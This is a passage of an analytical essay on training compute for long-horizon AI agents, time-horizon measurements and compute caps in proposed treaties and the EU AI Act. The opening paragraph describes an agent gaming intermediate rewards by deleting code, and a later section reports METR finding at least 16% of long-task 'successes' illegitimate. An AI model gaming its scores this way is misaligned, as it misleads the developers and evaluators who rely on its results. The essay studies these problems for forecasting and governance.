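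Intermediate scores give the agent more to exploit. If it earns a point for each file that no longer mentions the old date library, it can score by deleting the code that used the library. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that adding up scores for individual steps is a major cause of this behaviour, and that counting only the lowest score among the remaining steps greatly reduces it. Using the minimum stops many easy steps from making up for one disastrous step, but it also gives the agent less credit for a mostly good attempt.

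Someone also has to define and grade the parts. Garg, whose company builds training environments, describes rubrics with around 20 criteria and 10 sub-criteria for each, and warns that a judge model may score such long lists inconsistently. For a software deployment, the judge also has to inspect the running system, because a record that the agent requested a change doesn't show that the change worked.

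A judge the same size as the agent adds a quarter to the training compute if it reads the whole attempt once, because reading takes two FLOP per parameter per token and training takes eight. If it rereads the attempt for each of 20 criteria, judging takes five times as much compute as training. Garg proposes storing the attempt in a database so that the judge can look up the relevant parts. Cotra suggested that a small amount of human feedback might be enough to train a reward model, but people would still have to know which early actions lead to good results. The judge that labelled sub-agents' reports had the correct answer to compare them with, which doesn't exist for a new week-long project.

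The table applies these limits to the booking system. The last column is a judgement about how well a developer could teach each skill through short exercises.

| Skill | Where quick feedback could come from | Short substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every use of the old library | A known list of uses | Yes |
| Converting one module | The module's tests | Yes |
| Converting stored bookings | Counts and sample checks, which can miss rare records | Partly |
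| Continuing from yesterday's notes | Exercises that start from saved notes | Partly |
| Choosing conventions that suit all the modules | None until the modules run together | No |
| Ordering the work so the final switch is safe | A reviewer's opinion of the plan | No |
| Realising on day four that the day-one plan is wrong | None until the plan's consequences appear | No |

A developer might still invent short exercises for the last three skills, for example by simulating the later days of the project. Otherwise, the agent has to practise on whole migrations, which soon take up most of the training compute. If each part is a twentieth as long as the whole, full attempts use half of the compute even when the agent makes only one for every 20 attempts at parts. The agent could need far fewer full attempts if it learns most of this judgement from other, shorter work.

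## Whether skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones

An agent trained only on short tasks might still be able to do long ones. Similarly, an engineer can lead a year-long project without having practised on other year-long projects, because most of the work draws on skills learned over days and weeks. Curricula and subtask decomposition reduce the number of full-length attempts that training needs, but carry-over from short tasks could reduce it to zero. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the argument that training agents for long tasks will keep requiring a lot of compute.

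### Length as the inverse of the error rate

If each step fails independently with probability ε and any failure ruins the attempt, an agent completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a target success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the agent completes at that rate:

**n = ln(q) ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) ÷ ε**

For a success rate of 50%, n is about 0.69 ÷ ε. This is the constant-hazard model with length measured in steps instead of minutes. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) credit the derivation to Sinha and colleagues (2026) and use it to explain why time horizons grow exponentially. If the error rate falls by the same proportion each year, the length of task an agent can complete grows by a constant factor each year.

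| Error rate per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the task length an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, and the formula doesn't require the agent to have practised on tasks that long. On a ten-step task, the same change raises the success rate only from 90% to 99%. It therefore makes little difference to an engineer who checks the agent's code every ten steps, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible task can hand over one ten times as long.

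Short tasks may even be more efficient for removing an agent's last errors. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent passes a ten-step task 99% of the time, so in about 85% of groups of 16 attempts, every attempt succeeds and the agent learns nothing. But a group takes only 160 steps on this task, compared with about 11,000 on a 693-step task. For the same number of steps, the short task still produces about ten times as many groups with mixed results.

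The agent still has to make fewer errors. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate through pretraining alone would take about 90 times as much compute, so reinforcement learning on short tasks looks like the less compute-intensive way to reduce it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats step 600 as no harder than step 6, which is reasonable when a long task is a series of similar jobs. If the booking system has 200 modules and the agent can convert each without looking at the others, converting all of them takes more steps than converting one but no additional skill. Some work that takes people days needs only a short attempt from an agent. Garg gives the example of changing the colours throughout a large spreadsheet, which an analyst might do by hand over several days and an agent could do with a short script.

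Some steps in a long task depend on earlier ones, so one misread log can misdirect the rest of a week's work. The agent also has to remember its decisions after its early history no longer fits in its context, and a ten-step task gives it no practice at that. Reliability at each step can also fall as tasks get longer, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic.

Planning adds a kind of error that training on short tasks may never reduce. Suppose the agent chooses an unworkable plan for the migration with probability δ. Its chance of success becomes:

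**(1 − δ) × (1 − ε)ⁿ**

If the agent chooses a bad plan 60% of the time (δ) and has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step (ε), it completes a 693-step migration 20% of the time. Cutting ε to 0.01% raises this to 37%, but no further cut can raise it above 40%. To get past that limit, the developer would have to teach the agent to plan better, or to notice a bad plan in time to replace it.

The ability to recover from mistakes has the opposite effect, and an agent can learn much of it from short tasks, since a failed test looks much the same on the first day of a project as on the fifth. The formula can therefore underestimate success on long tasks where mistakes are visible and reversible, and overestimate it where they are hidden or irreversible.

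### Time horizons in 2026

METR's measurements show that the length of tasks models can complete has grown quickly. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. That month, Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, as recounted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By early March, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

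The interval is wide mainly because METR had few long tasks. Its suite of about 230 tasks had none over 30 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. A later METR analysis examined how much each source of uncertainty could change the results.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
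|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite happens to include | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve fitted to the results | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |

The growth rate is more certain than any single time-horizon estimate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158 days), compared with seven months for the period since 2019. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times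 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

As of October 2026, METR listed several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without time horizons. If the 129-day trend has continued since Opus 4.6 came out in February, the best models in December have a time horizon of about 60 hours, at least twice as long as any task in the suite METR used for Opus 4.6. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In METR's November update on this work, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

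Training attempts probably got longer during this growth, so it is weaker evidence for carry-over than it would be if they had stayed short. Mechanize forecast that attempts at the most advanced training tasks would grow fivefold in length, measured in tokens, in the year from August 2025. At a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. Tokens don't convert neatly into human hours, but the comparison doesn't suggest that the tasks models can do have lengthened much faster than the attempts they train on.

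METR's data also allow a rough check of the independent-step formula. The formula puts the 80% time horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, or 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's standard fit gave only a little over one hour. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks distort this fit. When its analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, much closer to the predicted ratio. So the data neither rule out the formula nor strongly support it.

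Skills may also carry over more easily between some task lengths than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If that's right, a model that can do two-minute tasks should need little extra training for half-hour ones, but the same wouldn't hold for tasks that take days.

A low error rate in one kind of work doesn't guarantee a low one in another. METR found time horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. The tasks in METR's main suite are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. But longer tasks aren't always harder. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, the models' success didn't correlate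 with the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

### Using more compute than in training

Skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones only if the model can keep making progress after using more compute on a task than it ever did in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes this ability from ordinary test-time scaling, in which a model does better when it uses more compute to answer.

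Under ordinary test-time scaling, a model whose reasoning never exceeded 100,000 tokens in training does better with 100,000 tokens than with 10,000, but no better with a million. Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that the early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were like this. If the model does improve with a million tokens, it has what he calls compute extrapolation. He believes AI companies began to master this only within the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains.

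Comparing test compute with the single largest training attempt would make the measure depend on outliers. If one training task used 10²¹ FLOP and all the others used 10¹⁷, the model would have learned very little about working at 10²¹. Tillman therefore compares test compute with a level N, chosen so that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. He describes extrapolation by two numbers:

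- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which more compute stops helping.
- The slope, p, shows how well the earlier trend continues. If f(C) is the score that the trend below N predicts for compute C, the actual score is f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute up to N. With a slope of 0.5, or half the earlier rate, the next tenfold increase adds 5 points, and with a slope of zero it adds nothing.

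A high ceiling would save a lot of training compute. With a ceiling of 20, an agent trained on million-token attempts could make use of 20 million tokens on a real task. Training on 20-million-token attempts instead would take 20 times as much compute, or about 10²¹ FLOP for a group of 64 attempts on the example model.

A model can use more tokens without doing a longer task. For example, it can use 20 million tokens trying thousands of approaches to one hard equation, without ever having to carry out a plan over several days. Compute extrapolation is probably necessary for tasks much longer than those in training, but it isn't sufficient.

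The evidence on how far models extrapolate is mixed. *E3* reports that most existing reasoning models don't extrapolate well beyond the token budget they trained on. It proposes training models to explore within a single attempt, by testing several hypotheses or by generating, checking and refining an answer, which developers can teach on short attempts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past some number of tokens in every release period, although that number has grown over time. It also estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it.

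AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success on narrow cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the compute allowed per task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only at higher budgets. Whether this counts as extrapolation depends on how much compute the models used per task in training. Tillman points out that people outside the companies don't know this.

The Reasoning Cache experiments had no such gap, because the researchers trained the model themselves. Their model kept improving up to 32 times the length of a training segment. But even the last segment began from a problem and a summary, much like the segments the model had trained on. Skills should carry over more easily when the agent's software can make a late stage of a long task look like a short task. This works less well for the booking system, because the agent's earlier changes remain in the code and the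 database regardless of what the summary contains.

Tillman also expects that agents can get further in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward, than in work where progress is hard to see. If he is right, skills learned on short tasks will carry over most easily to long tasks on which developers could also have given feedback partway through.

### A game and a proof

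OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system from the biological anchors report, beat the world champions in 2019 after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although matches typically last 20 to 45 minutes. A two-minute horizon usually means that a reward's weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every two minutes of delay. On that definition, a reward 20 minutes after an action counts about 1/22,000 as much as an immediate one, so training could hardly connect an opening move with the final victory. It relied on rewards during the match, such as those for collecting gold and destroying towers, and a team that does well at these usually wins.

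However, OpenAI trained the system by having it play whole matches against copies of itself, so the attempts were as long as the task. Only the period over which actions received credit was short. The system therefore shows that a developer can do without long credit assignment where progress is easy to score, but not that it can do without long attempts. Two-minute exercises from the start of a match would never have reached the late game, where the characters are much stronger and one lost fight can decide the result. A developer could start exercises from saved positions, as in a reverse curriculum, but would first need complete matches to get those positions from.

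A much larger effort came in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they did a total of 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. Tillman counts adding agents as another form of test-time scaling, so this could be an extreme case of compute extrapolation.

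Whether the project is evidence that skills carry over depends on how the agents were trained. If their training attempts lasted an hour or two and involved a handful of agents, skills from short attempts carried over to an enormous project. If they had trained in large teams for days, the result is much weaker evidence of carry-over. Neither the number of agents nor the 88-hour total shows how they were trained. The total also doesn't show how long each attempt lasted, because an agent may have worked for only a few minutes before passing on its results.

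### Long work that agents still get wrong

A proof is unusually easy to check. Agents' time horizons on checkable tasks keep growing, but agents do worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

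METR had reported a similar contrast for a single model earlier that month. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a task about training a small language model quickly. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain about this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

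Agents can also appear to succeed when they haven't. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged that at least 16% of those scored as successes were illegitimate. METR's estimates for the longest tasks are therefore probably somewhat too high. Training on long tasks with the same kind of scoring would also reward some of this behaviour.

These failures don't show that the agents needed longer training attempts. A philosophical argument can be scored quickly, so models' weakness at making one more likely comes from a lack of good feedback than of long practice. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. But long projects contain many such choices. If their quality becomes clear only weeks later, a developer needs either long training attempts or a reviewer who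 can judge the choices early.

### Short and full-length training on the same test

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of length from the effect of poor feedback. Motwani and colleagues' experiment with chained arithmetic problems comes close to doing this, because the grading is exact at every length and each training method used the same compute. The table compares their results for single-problem training with the independent-step formula's predictions for chains of five problems.

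| | Accuracy on single problems | Five-problem chains, as predicted | Five-problem chains, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.8% | 39% | 3.6% |
| After training on single problems only | 86.8% | 49% | 3.9% |

The improvement on single problems should have raised scores on the long chains by ten percentage points, but it raised them by only 0.3. On the same test, the curriculum did better, while training on five-problem chains alone did worse. Full-length practice therefore helped only after the model had worked up to that length.

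The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model, which could not keep track of its earlier answers. A leading model of 2026 probably has that skill before reinforcement learning starts. If so, improvement on short problems would carry over much better. Coding agents can also check intermediate results by running tests. The experiment still shows how carry-over can fail. The long task required a skill that the short task never used, and practice on the short task did not improve that skill.

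To run a comparable test on agents, a developer would train two copies of a strong model with equal compute, one on tasks of up to an hour and the other on a curriculum that reached ten hours, and then give both the same ten-hour projects. If the copy trained on short tasks did as well, the developer could leave the longest attempts out of later training runs, but would still have to pay for them at least once to find this out.

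## What a limit on training compute would still prevent

A compute cap limits how much a developer can train an agent on full-length tasks. This limit hardly matters if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones. If they don't, the cap's effect depends on its size and on which operations count towards it, and proposals differ widely on both.

### Which operations count

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them limit the size of a training run, with maximums ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

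The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, counting both training after pretraining and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Inspectors would have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP in advance.

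The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning (RL). Attempts generated during RL are part of that process, so they should count toward the limit, although the articles on training have no separate rule for them. Those articles also have no rule for synthetic data that another model produced beforehand.

The EU's AI Act sets thresholds for training compute but doesn't cap it. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate a model's training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement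 on them.

For this threshold, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same reasoning, failed RL attempts should count, although the rules for estimating compute don't mention them by name. The Commission doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train critics, reward models, or the teacher models used in distillation.

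When a provider trains its own model further, the extra compute counts toward the model's total. If a different company does the training, it normally takes on a provider's duties only when it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 300 times MIRI's limit on post-training.

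Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines a much higher cap with stricter counting. The table compares all three.

| | MIRI draft | EU AI Act | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²⁵ FLOP, which triggers duties | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Attempts generated during RL | Part of the training run, but no separate rule | Should count, but no separate rule | Count as part of fine-tuning |
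| Synthetic data | No explicit rule | Counts unless public | Counts |
| Training of a teacher model | No explicit rule | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Later training of an existing model | Counts as post-training | Counts towards the total if the provider does it; one-third rule for others | Added to the original total |

There is no settled standard for which compute a threshold should count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes disagreement over whether thresholds should cover only pretraining or also post-training and running the model.

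### How many long tasks a cap would allow

Under the eight-FLOP rule, training a model with N active parameters on one task takes 64 × 8 × N × T FLOP if the model makes 64 attempts of T tokens each. The table shows how many tasks a developer could train a model on with 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding the compute used for attention.

| Tokens per attempt | 10 billion active parameters | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
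|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 million | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 million | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |

At Epoch AI's rate for agents that work from screenshots, 100 million tokens lasts about seven eight-hour days. A text-only agent could take much longer to use that many.

The table assumes that all 10²⁴ FLOP go to RL. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could use only a tenth of that for post-training, so the example model with 100 billion active parameters could train on 2,000 tasks at a million tokens per attempt, or on 20 tasks at 100 million tokens per attempt. Pretraining a new model would also have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for about 1.7 trillion tokens of text at this model size.

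A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would prevent much less. If all of that compute went to RL, the example model could train on about 200,000 tasks at 100 million tokens per attempt. Golubev and colleagues' coding agent trained on only 7,249 tasks, all of them far shorter.

Cost would also limit a developer. At $3 per GPU-hour and 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $8 million and 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $8 billion. A large AI company would therefore reach the lower cap long before it ran out of money. At the higher cap, the cost of long attempts might limit it as much as the law does.

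Attention makes the longest attempts harder to fit within a compute limit. With full attention, a single attempt of 100 million tokens would take the example model about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't cover even one group of 64 attempts. If the agent replaced its history with a summary every 100,000 tokens, the same compute would cover about 110 tasks.

It is unknown whether 200 tasks would be enough. They would give the agent about 12,500 attempts, while Tang and colleagues' agent made only 5,120 at their longest limit. At 100 million tokens each, 5,120 attempts would take the example model 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within MIRI's general limit but four times its post-training limit. The post-training limit would allow that many attempts only up to about 24 million tokens each, or a little under two days of screenshot-based work. But Tang and colleagues' agent was learning to answer research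 questions, and learning to complete a week-long project could take far more practice.

### Using the same budget on shorter attempts

A curriculum or subtask decomposition would let the developer train on many more tasks, but fewer full-length ones. The next table shows several ways to divide 10²⁴ FLOP when training an agent that has to learn tasks of 100 million tokens. The curricula use five lengths, from 10,000 tokens to 100 million, each ten times the one before. In the rows that give a value of q, the number of tasks falls with length as in Cotra's decay model.

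| Training method | Tasks of any length | Tasks at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length tasks only | 195 | 195 |
| Curriculum, equal numbers at each length | 880 | 176 |
| Curriculum, q = 0.8 | 70,000 | 112 |
| Curriculum, q = 0.9 | 425,000 | 42 |
| 20 parts of 5 million tokens for every full task | 2,050 | 98 |

With q = 0.9, the agent would practise on 425,000 tasks, but only 42 would be full-length. This helps only if the shorter tasks teach the agent enough that 42 full-length ones suffice. A cap would therefore most restrict skills that an agent can learn only from whole projects, such as choosing conventions that suit every module of a booking system.

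Scoring the parts of each task separately could also produce more feedback from the same attempts, up to about 160 times as much in the booking-system example. The developer could then get far more training under the same cap.

Never training on full-length rollouts would save the most compute. The Reasoning Cache experiments used segments of 16,000 tokens, and 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough for about 1.2 million groups of 64 such segments. If summaries worked as well for a week of software engineering as they did for mathematics, the cap would hardly restrict this kind of training.

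### Slower compute growth and time horizons

A different way to estimate the effect of a cap is to look at how compute has affected the length of tasks models can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which take compute as well. Over the long run:

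**growth in time horizon = e × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)**

They estimate e at about 0.45, so with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute would give a time horizon 2.8 times as long. The other constant, r, measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experiments, and they set it at about 0.95. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

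Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They describe the evidence as limited and had to infer many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

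They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the earlier trend had continued. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because higher reliability takes longer to reach and more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown.

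The forecast assumes that research can't speed up much without more compute. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. That assumption looks less safe now than in 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building AI. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If they are included, halving compute growth cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

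The dates also look too late. At METR's more recent doubling time of 129 days, models would reach a one-month time horizon (about 167 working hours) in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The relationship between the two growth rates could still hold even if the dates are wrong.

Unlike the slowdown in the forecast, a cap on individual training runs wouldn't limit the total compute used for experiments. If training compute stopped growing while experimental compute kept growing at its old rate, the formula implies that time horizons would grow about half as fast as before. They would stop growing only if experimental compute stopped growing too. The model treats all training compute alike, so it can't show whether a cap would slow progress on long tasks more than on short ones.

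### Training on top of existing models

A cap on new training would leave existing models in place, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding agent trained from Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 had already undergone extensive RL for coding, but Cognition's additional RL improved it further.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
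|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Further RL brought an open model close to the best closed models on two of these benchmarks but left it far behind on the third. RL on very long tasks can't explain the gains, since SWE-2 averages only 53 to 98 steps per FrontierCode task, depending on the effort setting.

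The MIRI draft might permit a run like this. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V4, it has about 86 billion active parameters. With 64 attempts per task and 131,000 tokens per attempt, as in Zhang's coding example, the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover about 17,000 tasks. At 10 million tokens per attempt, it would cover only about 230. So the limit would allow a lot of further training on tasks like the ones agents do now, but make it hard to train them on much longer ones.

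### Copying long work from a larger model

A developer can also train a smaller model to imitate records of long tasks that a stronger model has completed. KLong's agent made most of its gains this way. Imitation takes six FLOP per parameter per token, because the new model doesn't have to generate the attempts. Training the example model on 10,000 records of a million tokens each would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, excluding attention, which is below the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. The draft allows companies to keep running existing models, so they could produce the records without new training.

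How much a limit would restrict copying depends heavily on which compute counts toward it. The European Commission would count the compute used to generate private records but not the compute used to train the teacher. *Keep the Future Human* would count the teacher's training toward the new model's total, so anyone who copied from a model close to the cap would have little compute left for further training.

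The timing of a cap may matter as much as its size, because imitation needs a teacher that can already do the work. If a cap took effect before anyone had trained an agent to complete month-long projects, developers would have no such agent to copy, whereas a later cap could still let the skill spread to other models.

### The same compute goes further each year

A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much in two years as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP does now. If RL improved equally fast, a developer under the same cap could train on attempts about nine times as long every two years. The estimate comes from language models, and RL for long tasks could improve faster or slower.

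The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as compute. The restricted research includes general methods that would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute needed for training, which could include critics, self-distillation and better curricula. The treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds, but this would make them harder to enforce because smaller groups of chips could exceed them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 GPUs could already reach 10²² FLOP in about a week.

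### Using more compute after training

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use to improve their models, while laws still assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs. A training cap doesn't limit how long a finished model can work or how many copies can work together. Using longer runs or more copies to make up for less training takes much more compute on every task. A company might accept that for a few valuable projects, but probably not for every customer.

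Aguirre would also limit an AI system's running speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The example model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write a token, so this limit would allow about five million copies to write 100 tokens a second each. Even if the hardware ran at a tenth of its peak speed, 500,000 copies could run, which is 50 times the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. A limit that high wouldn't prevent very large projects, although more copies can't always replace training on long tasks.

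### Making a cap harder to avoid

Counting rollouts would close one of the largest potential gaps in a limit on training compute. By the eight-FLOP rule, a limit that counted only updates would allow a third more attempts than one that also counted rollouts. In the agent training that *Divergent Paths* analysed, generation took most of the compute, so an updates-only limit would allow about nine times as many.

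The European Commission's rules might have this gap for smaller models. For models that don't pose systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, and it's unclear whether that includes the compute used to generate attempts. The broader definition applies when a provider checks whether a model has crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

Inspectors would also have to find the rollouts. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow connections between chips could limit a data centre to running existing models, because training needs much faster connections. But generating rollouts only requires running a model, so a developer could do it in a data centre approved for ordinary use, then send the records elsewhere for the training updates. The draft's other checks might catch this, since inspectors could rerun declared work to see whether it matches the operator's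 report.

A separate limit on post-training would directly restrict RL on strong existing models. Under a single cap that counted only new training, the owner of a model like K3 could use all 10²⁴ FLOP for RL. MIRI's post-training limit would reduce this to 10²³ FLOP. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, only MIRI's gives a figure for such a limit.

That limit applies to each run, however, and it's unclear from the articles on training how to treat several runs on the same model. Ten runs of just under 10²³ FLOP could add up to almost 10²⁴. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but the rule would be clearer if it counted the total compute across runs. The Commission already counts compute this way for a provider's own models, though the one-third rule is looser when another company does the training.

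Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute. If the figures separated rollouts from updates and pretraining from RL, outsiders could see whether a company was using more of its compute for long attempts.

### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

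Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his argument in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI tests this on its internal source code and reports the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. If this is a natural logarithm, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

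A limit on loss would deal with one of the main weaknesses of a compute cap. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the compute, it can train a better one without exceeding a compute cap, but a loss limit would still hold it to the same level of predictive ability. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who called perplexity a better measure for this purpose than compute alone because efficiency gains account for so much of progress.

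But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in RL, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more compute into RL, which might be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss on different private code, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

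The shift to RL could be large for agents that do long tasks. A company that had reached the loss limit could still train on attempts of any length, constrained only by cost. At the GPU prices used above, $1 billion would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train the example model on around 23,000 tasks at 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 20 under MIRI's post-training limit.

Regulators could combine a loss limit on pretraining with a compute limit on RL. The loss limit would account for more efficient pretraining, and the compute limit would restrict practice on long tasks. Pachocki's proposal would allow this combination, because Kaplan describes its limits as based on loss and other measurements. A loss limit might also make RL less efficient, since a weaker pretrained model would succeed less often on long tasks and need more attempts to learn from them.
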